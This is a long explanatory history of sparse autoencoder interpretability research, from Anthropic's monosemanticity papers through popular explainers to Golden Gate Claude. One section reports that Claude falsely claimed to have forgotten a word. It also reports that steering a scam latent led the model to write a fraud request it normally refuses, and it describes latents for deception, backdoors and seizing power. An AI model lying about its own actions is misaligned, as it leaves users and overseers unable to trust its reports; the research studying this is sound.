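In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a smaller model than Cunningham's study had, a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, compared with at most 50 million in Cunningham's study, and made dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Because the model has only one layer, each latent has a nearly linear effect on the model's output, so the researchers could see which next tokens it makes more likely. They published an online browser of the latents with the paper.

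Most of the analysis in "Towards Monosemanticity" concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The share is 25% at the latent's weakest activations and 98% at its strongest. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron that tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing the latent at a high value made the model produce them. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's outputs, so these effects are better evidence that the model uses the latent than the pattern of its activations is.

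The researchers had picked that example because it was easy to check. For a fairer sample, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each rating covered a narrow band of activation strengths, to avoid the earlier mistake of judging a neuron only by its strongest firings. The median score out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not guess at a meaning. The sample was small, with 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. In a larger automated test, Anthropic's language model, Claude, used descriptions of latents and neurons to judge which tokens each one promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

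The team measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. The model's loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had deleted the layer's output, so they counted 79% as recovered. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. These percentages make the method look better than it is, because deleting a whole layer is an easy baseline to beat. The researchers mention in an appendix that a transformer trained from scratch with far fewer neurons can reach similar percentages.

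Finally, they trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start. For each latent in one model, they looked for the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91. The latents are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But both models learned from the same text, so the comparison can't show whether a latent reflects how the models work or only regularities in that text.

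### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary could use several latents for what a smaller one covered with a single latent, which they called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit latent was much less likely to predict another digit, which is correct because the model's tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. None of them had expected a tiny model to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data.

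Latents for common words split much further. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts. A general latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words like "denominator" and "remainder", while a more specific one for "the" in machine learning writing promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

The team favored the explanation that a model has a large, fixed set of true features, many of them in tight groups, and that a small dictionary summarizes each group with one latent. On this view, researchers don't need to know the correct number of latents, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a usable coarse picture. The team also considered that features might not be discrete. If a model represents some properties as continuous surfaces in activation space, larger dictionaries could keep dividing them indefinitely.

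The L1 penalty might also cause some of the splitting. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" by perpendicular directions, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents have a total L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One latent pointing along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so its penalty is only 1.41. The penalty therefore favors a special latent for "the in physics" even if the model has no such feature. Anthropic's team recognized this possibility but thought many of the combinations were probably real. A model that only adds up "words that follow *the*" and "words common in physics" makes vaguer predictions than one that represents the combination separately.

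The results did not fit the geometry of the 2022 toy model, in which features push one another apart and end up evenly spaced. Instead, related latents had similar directions. The researchers concluded that their earlier picture was "missing something crucial" and suspected that features sit close together when they promote similar next tokens. The results still made them more confident in some version of superposition.

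### No way to mark the answers

Conjecture could check the dictionaries it learned from synthetic data against the true features, because it had generated the data itself. For language models, where the true features were unknown, Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single measure of dictionary quality. They did not find one, and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data, but the dictionaries that did best by this measure were often not the sparse or interpretable ones. They ended up relying on their own reading of the latents, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models.

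Nanda's replication is an example of what these checks can miss. Many of the latents were interpretable, but more than half belonged to a group that almost never fired and had nearly identical encoder directions. On one input, 95% of the group fired together. The same direction appeared when Nanda retrained the autoencoder from a new random start, which suggests that it was a property of the model, but Nanda could not work out what it meant. Bricken's team had found a similar group of rarely firing latents, treated it as a by-product of training, and left it out of their ratings.

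In the control experiment that gave their most awkward result, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model's activations. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Jermyn rated the real model's latents higher, but the median automated score was higher for the scrambled model's, because a latent that fires on one word is very easy to describe. A later paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across a range of model sizes.

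## Essays and video lectures for a wider audience, 2022 to 2025

The toy-model paper and the first autoencoder reports are long, and others soon explained them to readers who would not have worked through them alone. Neel Nanda recorded a reading of the toy-model paper, and Robert Huben rewrote Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders for LessWrong. The blogger Scott Alexander explained Anthropic's October 2023 paper in a popular essay. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, ended a 2024 lesson on language models by explaining superposition.

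### Explanations for people entering the field

Nanda's first recording was about a different Anthropic paper, on the mathematics of transformers. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he recalled talking into a laptop microphone for three hours, until 3 a.m. The video got about 5,000 views, and several people told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they heard him go through it. Later he recorded with a partner, mainly because having an appointment kept him from putting it off. He recorded *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition* with Jess Smith. They concentrated on the high-level ideas and did not get through the whole paper.

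The written companion, Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, contains more of the qualifications. After describing the geometric clusters, Nanda asks, "Does this generalise to real models? Extremely unclear!" He guesses that opposite pairs are the most likely to generalise. In the interview he said he would bet that most of the geometry doesn't happen in real models, because it is "too cute by half".

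Nanda did expect one result to carry over, which is that networks share dimensions more readily as features become rarer. He added that in real text some pairs of features never occur on the same token, since no single token can complete both "social security" and "blood pressure".

The glossary also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, and storing features from computing with them. As Chan noted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, most written resources draw the first distinction clearly, so people who confuse the two terms probably did not learn to do so from these texts.

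Huben wanted to put Conjecture's report into language that made sense to him, and he began by labelling its assumptions as conjectures. The first is that activation space contains special directions that match concepts people understand, and that a few of these are enough to explain what the model does. For example, a state made of 2 × royal, 0.5 × male and 3 × young would mean that the model is "thinking about" a prince. The second is that only a few features are active on any input, always with positive strengths. Huben showed how this helps with the simplest case, in which only one feature is active at a time. Each feature then has its own ray from the origin, and even a plane has room for any number of rays.

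Huben also reported that the method had worked much less well on the language model than on synthetic data. He listed "the conjectures are wrong" as a possible reason, along with undertrained autoencoders and unrealistic synthetic data. He disagreed with Conjecture about one result. Sharkey and colleagues had expected that an undersized dictionary would learn mixtures of features that often occur together. Huben pointed out that in their own synthetic data, a dictionary half the correct size seemed to agree best with larger ones. He suggested that small dictionaries learn the most common features first.

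### "Inside every AI is a bigger AI"

Alexander wrote *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2023, for people with no background. He warns that he "might, just barely, sort of understand this". He explains superposition with a pentagon, whose five corners are concepts stored by two neurons. For example, 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second means "dog", while 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second means "apple". More corners allow more concepts but also more confusion, since "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". Alexander then describes the experiment with 400 features, from tetrahedra to square antiprisms, and says he doesn't know why the shapes stop there.

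Alexander relays a friend's warning that nobody should expect pentagons and square antiprisms in GPT-4, which probably does something incomprehensible in 1000-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues had been similarly cautious. But Alexander then calls whatever GPT-4 does "the 1000-dimensional equivalent" of the shapes, which the toy-model results don't establish. In the later theory of Guo and colleagues, large networks have nearly random directions and no such shapes.

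Elhage and colleagues offered as a hypothesis the idea that the real AI simulates a bigger one. Alexander wrote that they "go on to prove" that the real AI can run computations in the simulated one, and that in some sense an abstract five-neuron AI does all the cognition. But the network whose features form a pentagon only copies its input. The evidence for computation came from a separate toy network that learned to compute absolute values. The dispute over how far such results extend was still going on in 2026.

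Some readers immediately disliked the wording. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten wrote that describing ordinary polysemantic neurons as simulating extra neurons was like saying that a lever simulates a larger lever. Another thought that "a more powerful AI" led laypeople to make the wrong comparisons. A third recalled that Karl Pribram had written in 1969 about concepts spread over populations of neurons, and offered a parallel from linguistics, in which 14 yes-or-no features distinguish the 38 to 49 phonemes of English. The parallel is only partial, and the essay doesn't make the difference clear. A chart of phonemes describes one phoneme at a time, whereas a network in superposition can add several features into one vector and still read them separately.

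Alexander also confused the language model with the autoencoder. One latent in Anthropic's dictionary responds to "God" and makes the next tokens "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" more likely. Alexander supposed that the toy AI had too few real neurons to keep God separate from Godzilla, and he described feature splitting as the result of moving from an AI with 512 features to one with 16,384. Those numbers are dictionary sizes, and Bricken and colleagues trained all the dictionaries on the same 512-neuron model. A larger dictionary might separate God from Godzilla with no change to the model. Someone who learned about splitting from the essay would attribute it to bigger AIs, though it may be due partly to the dictionary.

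His figure of "over 100 billion neurons" for GPT-4 looks like a similar mistake, confusing neurons with parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but only about 4.7 million neurons in its MLP layers.

Alexander included the paper's warning about cost. A dictionary 100 times as wide as a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model. He added his own worry that explaining one decision could involve millions of features, so people would need another AI to read them, and that AI might lie. He left out the control experiment with scrambled weights and the team's failure to find a single measure of dictionary quality, which were stronger reasons to doubt that anyone had "seen its soul".

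### A lesson on how a model might store a fact

In *How might LLMs store facts*, the written version of the 3Blue1Brown lesson, Sanderson and Sun (2024) build one neuron by hand. They assume that a model has nearly perpendicular directions for the first name Michael, the surname Jordan and basketball. The neuron's input weights are the sum of the first two directions, and its bias is −1. A vector that contains both names gives 2 − 1 = 1. Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the neuron is inactive. When it is active, its output weights add the basketball direction to the vector.

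Sanderson then warns that real neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature like this one, and he introduces superposition as a possible reason. He argues that a high-dimensional space can hold far more directions than it has dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, at angles between 85 and 95 degrees. By this argument, each MLP layer in GPT-3, which has just under 50,000 neurons, could represent vastly more than 50,000 features. Sanderson says this "might explain" why models improve so much with size.

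He hedges carefully, but the lesson omits the toy model's central condition, that features must be rare. The word "sparse" appears only in "sparse autoencoder," a search term for viewers who want to learn more.

### How many directions fit

Sanderson attributes the exponential growth in the number of such directions to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as Elhage and colleagues had done in a brief remark. Under the lemma, any N points can be mapped into a space with a number of dimensions proportional to log N, while the distance between any two points changes by at most a small chosen percentage. If the points are the tips of N perpendicular vectors, the vectors stay nearly perpendicular after the mapping, so the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions.

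*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) notes that the lemma tends to give poor numerical estimates below several thousand dimensions, and the blog Longest path search finds that the two statements do not obviously match one-to-one. Simon Says' *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025) tries to fill in the mathematics that the toy-model paper skipped, "for us mere mortals".

Choosing directions at random gives a simpler argument. Jeff Edmonds, a computer scientist at York University, worked it out after watching the 3Blue1Brown video. In m dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 have an overlap (dot product) of typical size 1/√m, which is 0.009 for the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. The chance that the overlap exceeds some limit δ shrinks roughly as e^(−δ²m/2). Since n vectors form about n²/2 pairs, Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, concludes that all of the pairs are likely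 to stay within the limit if

n = e^(δ²m/4)

This count is conservative because one bad pair disqualifies the whole set. We can instead draw many more vectors and discard one from each bad pair, which leaves at least e^(δ²m/2)/4 vectors. The two counts in 12,288 dimensions are as follows.

| Allowed deviation from 90 degrees | Largest overlap δ | Random draw with no bad pairs | After discarding bad pairs |
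|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.017 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2° | 0.035 | 42 | 440 |
| 3° | 0.052 | 4,500 | 5 million |
| 5° | 0.087 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 5.7° | 0.1 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10²⁶ |

The space always has 12,288 exactly perpendicular directions, so the guarantees for 1 and 2 degrees add nothing, while the guarantee for 5 degrees is enormous. The number of nearly perpendicular directions therefore depends heavily on how far from perpendicular they may be, and also on the number of dimensions. *how much superposition is there*, a LessWrong post, finds that random vectors are already close to the best possible packing, and that 16,000 features in 768 dimensions overlap more than trillions do in 4,000 or more. Edmonds's formula gives the same ordering, with a largest overlap of about 0.22 for 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions and 0.16 for a trillion in 4,096.

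All of this concerns pairs of features, but a network has to read one feature while many others are present. Edmonds shows that with k features present, the error can reach δk in the worst case but usually grows only as √k, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

Suppose a million on-off features have random directions in 12,288 dimensions, and a later layer counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. With 100 features present, the interference on any other feature has a typical size of 0.09, and an absent feature is counted as present in only about one input in 70. With the same directions but 1,000 features present, the typical size is 0.29, and about 40,000 absent features are counted as present on every input.

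The exponential count is usable only if few features are active at once, a condition the lesson leaves out. Edmonds finds that the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k log n, in line with the compressed-sensing bound. Sanderson concludes that a space ten times as large can hold far more than ten times as many separate ideas. This is true if the number of ideas present at once stays small, but if each idea keeps the same chance of being present, capacity grows only about tenfold, as Elhage and colleagues had calculated.

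Protecting against every possible combination of features takes far more dimensions. Keeping the worst-case error below 0.5 with 100 features present requires δ to be below 0.005. For a million features, Edmonds's formula then gives about 2.2 million dimensions. Storing features as directions and reading them back reliably are different requirements. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, likewise split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims.

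### The demonstration that went wrong

In the video version of the lesson, Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran a program that nudged them towards being perpendicular. The final plot appeared to show every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

On the lesson's web page, Sanderson and Sun explain that this was a mistake. The program barely penalised pairs that ended up pointing in almost the same or opposite directions, and those pairs went unnoticed at the edges of the plot. Sanderson now thinks the result he showed isn't possible.

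A short calculation proves him right. For any n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of all n × n overlaps, counting each vector's overlap of 1 with itself, add up to at least n²/m. If no two different vectors overlap by more than δ, then

n + n(n − 1)δ² ≥ n²/m

In 100 dimensions, at most 103 vectors can all be within 1 degree of perpendicular to each other. The same inequality shows that 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.0995. Random vectors already have a typical overlap of about 0.1, so the program could barely reduce it. One way to still get a tall, narrow peak at 90 degrees is to place the vectors along 100 perpendicular axes, with 100 vectors on each. Then 99% of pairs are exactly perpendicular, and the other 1% are at 0 or 180 degrees.

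A viewer, Nicholas Yoder, investigated further, and Sanderson and Sun list his findings on the same page. With a tolerance of 1 degree, nothing interesting happens below about 250,000 dimensions. With 5 degrees, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors and probably more than 10¹⁷. Both findings agree reasonably well with the random-vector argument. At 1 degree, Edmonds's formula first gives more directions than dimensions at about 160,000 dimensions, and at 5 degrees the discarding method guarantees more than 10¹⁹ directions in GPT-3's space. The video's broader point therefore holds, but its demonstration used a case in which it fails.

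Yoder expanded this work into an essay, "Beyond Orthogonality", which presents the work as a technical correction that Sanderson had welcomed. The essay concludes that embeddings of 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions have "more than adequate capacity for representing human knowledge and reasoning". In September 2025 the user lawrenceyan posted it to the discussion site Hacker News as *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, where it received 286 points and 94 comments.

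Several commenters thought that the conclusion went too far. One complained that Yoder had ignored the existing mathematics of spherical codes, which deals with this problem. The same commenter found the axis of a graph ambiguous, and said that on one reading Yoder had extrapolated from two vectors to 10²⁰⁰. Another argued that keeping unrelated vectors apart is the easy part, because a model also has to keep related concepts at the right distances. This last objection is more serious for superposition, because related latents in Anthropic's dictionaries had similar directions, and a count of nearly perpendicular directions leaves out much of that structure.

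### Room is not use

The number of directions that fit is a property of the space, so a network with random weights has room for as many as a trained one with the same 12,288 dimensions, whether or not it represents anything. The calculation answers the objection to superposition that the extra features would have nowhere to go, but it can't show that training put them there.

Nanda's glossary gives a better argument for superposition. A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a 768-dimensional residual stream has to distinguish all of those tokens, so there "almost has to be" superposition. This is persuasive if each token counts as a feature. But a model could also build its token vectors from a smaller number of shared properties, as the arithmetic with "king" and "queen" suggests, and then the size of the vocabulary would not be enough to show superposition.

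Sanderson also applies the argument about the embedding space to the neurons inside an MLP layer. Those neurons compute new features, and Adler and Shavit found that the limit on how many features a layer can compute grows roughly with the square of its number of neurons. Ignoring constants, the limit is about 150 million features for a layer of GPT-3's size. This is compatible with the lesson's claim of "orders of magnitude more" than 50,000, but not with exponential growth.

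### What readers and viewers did next

Alexander ended his essay by telling readers who understood it all to consider joining the alignment teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, or a training programme such as MATS. Merck used those lines as the epigraph to *Demonstrating Superposition*, a programming exercise that rebuilt the toy-model paper's opening figure in C using only the standard library. Merck derived by hand the training steps that modern software automates. Merck's animation shows the network settling on an arrangement that is not the best one, a problem that Elhage and colleagues had also met.

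Some of Sanderson's viewers explored the mathematics themselves. In *Testing the Curse of Dimensionality*, Oberbrunner (2024) checked that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Edmonds started a paper, said that its results were probably not new, and asked for co-authors. Its last calculation predicts that opposite pairs are worth using only when a network has at least 2n²/k dimensions. For one of the toy-model experiments, that minimum is 400 dimensions, but the network had 5. Edmonds concluded that "there must be something wrong with this analysis."

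Other writers repeated the mistakes. Wells copied the faulty demonstration, including its range of 89 to 91 degrees, into the study notes *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*. In *Toy Models of Superposition, 2022*, cjgwang recommended Nanda's video as "super helpful" and repeated the picture of a larger network. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter was tired of hearing that language models are quantum "because superposition". Another blamed newcomers' sloppy habits on the informal style of Anthropic's web articles, which are often their introduction to the field.

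The explanations led some people to write code and prove things, but these few accounts come from people who chose to write about what they had read or watched, so they can't show how large the effect was. Alexander's essay and the 3Blue1Brown lesson can't have started the turn to dictionary learning, because Conjecture, Cunningham's group and Anthropic had all published work on sparse autoencoders before the essay appeared, and the lesson came nearly a year after it. Both may have brought people into that work, though. In 2023 Nanda estimated that the whole field had 30 to 50 people, so even a few recruits would have mattered.

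## Feature browsers and Golden Gate Claude, 2023 to 2024

A dictionary of several thousand latents is unreadable as a table of numbers, so the browser that Anthropic published with its October 2023 paper gave each latent its own web page. In May 2024, the company let the public talk to a model in which one latent was turned up so far that nearly every answer mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. People who would never train an autoencoder could now see latents, though mostly at high activations.

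### How to read a latent's page

The browser's page for the Arabic-script latent, for example, displays the texts on which the latent fired most strongly, with each token shaded by activation strength, followed by samples from weaker activation bands. A histogram shows how often the latent fires at each strength.

Another part lists the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the weights that lead from the layer to the output to get one number for each token in the vocabulary. For the Arabic latent, most of these numbers are close to zero, and a few much higher ones belong mainly to Arabic characters and pieces of them. In a model with more than one layer, this calculation leaves out the latent's effects through later layers.

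Underlines in the sample texts mark the tokens that the model predicted worse or better when the researchers set the latent to zero. Claude also wrote a label for each latent by guessing how a person would describe it. The forum user TauZero, who urged others to browse the site for themselves, quoted the label "Abstract adjectives/verbs in credit/debt legal text".

If the texts that most strongly activate a latent contain Arabic and the tokens it promotes include Arabic characters, a reader will infer that the latent detects Arabic script and helps the model continue it. The autoencoder learned only from activations, so a match between the texts and the tokens suggests that the model uses the latent in its predictions.

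The site covered 90 dictionaries. A second view showed every latent active on each token of 25 texts, and a map placed latents with similar directions near each other.

### Neuronpedia

Anthropic's browser covered only Anthropic's own dictionaries. The software engineer Johnny Lin built a public alternative, Neuronpedia, which began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it then became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly and wrote a description, which a language model scored. In *Neuronpedia*, Lin described the aim as a "Wikipedia for neurons" that required no technical knowledge. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

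Lin told readers about the game in a comment under Scott Alexander's essay on monosemanticity. Alexander then listed "johnny_lin's attempt to gamify explaining AI" among the good comments in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305*. Few links between the popular explanations and the research tools are this easy to trace.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. He and the independent researcher Joseph Bloom rebuilt the site around sparse autoencoders. Its pages use code by Callum McDougall that reproduces Anthropic's layout. In *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024), Lin and Bloom warned that "maximum activating examples can be misleading", so they let users type in their own text and see whether a latent fires. They were "cautiously optimistic" about sparse autoencoders and hoped the site would help people find out quickly if the method was bad.

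By March 2025, Neuronpedia held more than 60 million latents and other directions from 11 models, with more than 50 million descriptions. Language models must have written nearly all the descriptions, since players had contributed only about 10,000. In 2026, Neuronpedia's dictionaries included those from AxBench, a study in which, according to its title, simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering.

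### Dictionaries for a commercial model

The one-layer model of 2023 could barely write, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a useful model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, two and a half months after its release. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers, so training the dictionary takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They also suspected that models spread some features over several layers. The residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so it should combine the pieces of such a feature from earlier layers, though not those from later ones.

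They trained three dictionaries and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire once in 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

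Many latents were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One in the smallest dictionary fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python function. When the researchers wrote new inputs, it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on the same mistake in an English sentence, which suggests that it represented coding errors rather than typos. When they fixed the latent at a high value, the model predicted an error message for correct code. At a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that the faulty code would have given without the bug. These tests are much more convincing than a list of the texts that activate the latent most, because each could have ruled out the explanation.

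The latents also worked outside the autoencoder's training data, which was all text. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on pictures of the bridge, and it was the strongest latent, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how common it was. A dictionary with 12 million live latents had roughly an even chance of containing a concept that came up once in 12 million tokens, so a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of containing one that came up once in a billion. The missing concepts may still be represented by combinations of latents, as when latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York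 state" together identify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues thought Claude probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Claude had. This was a problem for the 2022 plan, which relied on a complete list of features to support claims about what a model would never do.

### Latents for deception, flattery and weapons

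To find latents related to possible harms, the researchers gave the model prompts about a topic and noted which latents fired. They often discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. They found latents for security flaws in code, backdoors, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy and seizing power. The backdoor latent also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and jewelry with a USB drive inside.

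Fixing these latents at high values changed the model's behavior. With the latent for unsafe code at five times its maximum, Claude wrote code that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a well-known kind of security bug. With the scam latent at ten times its maximum, it wrote a fraudulent request for a million dollars, which it normally refused to do.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they fixed this latent at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The latents with the most similar directions covered trade-offs, opposing principles and legal conflict as well as guilt, and activating a latent for honesty also led to a truthful answer, so the experiment does not establish that Claude had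 felt torn about lying.

Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warned against this kind of interpretation. A model trained on a wide range of text has read about betrayal and killer robots, so it is unsurprising that it has latents for them. Knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and both differ from actually lying. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, the active latents included ones for ghosts, robots and AI that escapes human control. They pointed out that a model might use the latent for escaping AI to explain that its training had made it harmless. They also said that their work did not show that any of the latents were useful for safety, only that many might be. Next, they wanted to study when such latents fire.

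The labels need to be read as cautiously as the latents. According to the main text, one latent represents "treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. The texts that activate it most strongly describe situations such as a company adding advertisements once it dominates a market. The appendix labels the same latent "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits those texts better and sounds less alarming. Another latent fires when people say that they too are orphans or wear braces. It appears under sycophancy in the main text and under deception and social manipulation in the appendix. A reader who sees only the category and the label may think that the researchers found something more sinister than they did.

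### A model that kept mentioning a bridge

The bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. The researchers steered the model with it by changing the activations at the middle layer in three steps.

1. They ran the autoencoder on the activation vector x and kept the difference between x and its reconstruction.
2. They replaced the latent's activation, f, with a fixed value, c, and computed the reconstruction again.
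3. They added the difference back and let the remaining layers continue from the result.

If d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, these steps amount to

x′ = x + (c − f)d

The researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at a fixed value at every token of every input. In the paper, this value was ten times the latent's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data, and it made the model begin to describe itself as the bridge. Values inside the normal range usually had no interesting effect. Values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

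The paper appeared on Tuesday, 21 May 2024. Visitors to Claude's website could click a bridge icon and talk to the altered model for 24 hours. *Timeline of Claude*, a wiki page, dates this public version to 23 May. Anthropic announced the demonstration in *Golden Gate Claude* without saying what value it had used. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

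Willison (2024) called Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird" in a programming blog post titled *Golden Gate Claude*. When Willison asked for pet pelican names, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's orange color and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels began with a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater. The answers appeared above a notice to users not to expect reasonable responses.

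In *Interpreting Interpretability*, a post for general readers, Kirby noted a lot of interest in the research from a non-technical audience and linked to a New York Times summary of the paper. Anthropic's announcement said that the company had found "millions of concepts" in Claude's "mind", but the paper's evidence does not show that each of the millions of latents is a concept. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote and tested explanations for 100 latents chosen at random from the smallest dictionary and for 100 random neurons. The latents were easier to explain on average.

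### What steering can establish

Anthropic wrote that being able to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It called the intervention a "precise, surgical change". *Timeline of Claude* goes further, describing the demonstration as "validating a new level of control and understanding".

The demonstration supports part of this. The researchers chose the label by looking at texts on which the latent fired. When they then turned the latent on in conversations unrelated to bridges, the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. This effect matched the label, and nobody had used it to find the latent, so the latent's direction has something to do with the bridge in the model's own processing.

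But the autoencoder contributes very little to the result. In a conversation about pretzels, the latent is normally inactive, so f is zero and the formula adds the same vector, c × d, at every token. Other steering methods get a vector to add more simply. One takes the average activations on a few texts that involve a concept and subtracts the average on texts that do not. If this vector also made Claude talk about the bridge, nobody would conclude that the method had decomposed the layer into its true features.

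Templeton and colleagues made this comparison for seven latents. They built each alternative vector from only one or two examples with the concept and about as many without it, and adjusted the strength of each vector by hand. For gender bias and agreement, the simple vectors steered the model about as well as the latents did. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the latents worked.

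The score of five to two overstates the case for the latents, because the researchers had picked seven cases in which steering with the latent already worked. They said that simple vectors might do as well or better with more examples, and later researchers measured this properly. They expected a dictionary to have the advantage of revealing directions nobody had thought to look for, such as the one for internal conflict. A LessWrong commentator agreed in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* that this openness to surprise was "a big deal".

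The size of the intervention is another reason for caution, because a latent at ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. The researchers suspected they needed such large values because they were changing only one latent, while in ordinary text several related ones fire together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five strongest latents responded to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of bridges, and famous landmarks. A steered answer therefore gives little information about what one of these latents contributes at normal strength.

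Removing a latent where it is naturally active is a better test of that. The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", set each active latent to zero in turn, and measured how much less the model preferred "Sacramento" to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. When the prompt was about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

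Templeton and colleagues admitted the example was "somewhat cherry-picked". On other prompts, the important latents often just represented the input or the output. Still, this evidence comes closer to explaining the model than the bridge demonstration does, because every latent starts at a value the model itself produced.

### What the strongest examples leave out

The Kobe Bryant test also shows that someone who reads only the most active latents can miss most of the ones that matter. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, the correlation between a latent's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

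A label chosen from the texts that activate a latent most strongly can also fail to describe the texts that activate it weakly. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to score about 1,000 activations of the bridge latent from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match for the label). The strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks, and many of the weakest matched poorly. A latent for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

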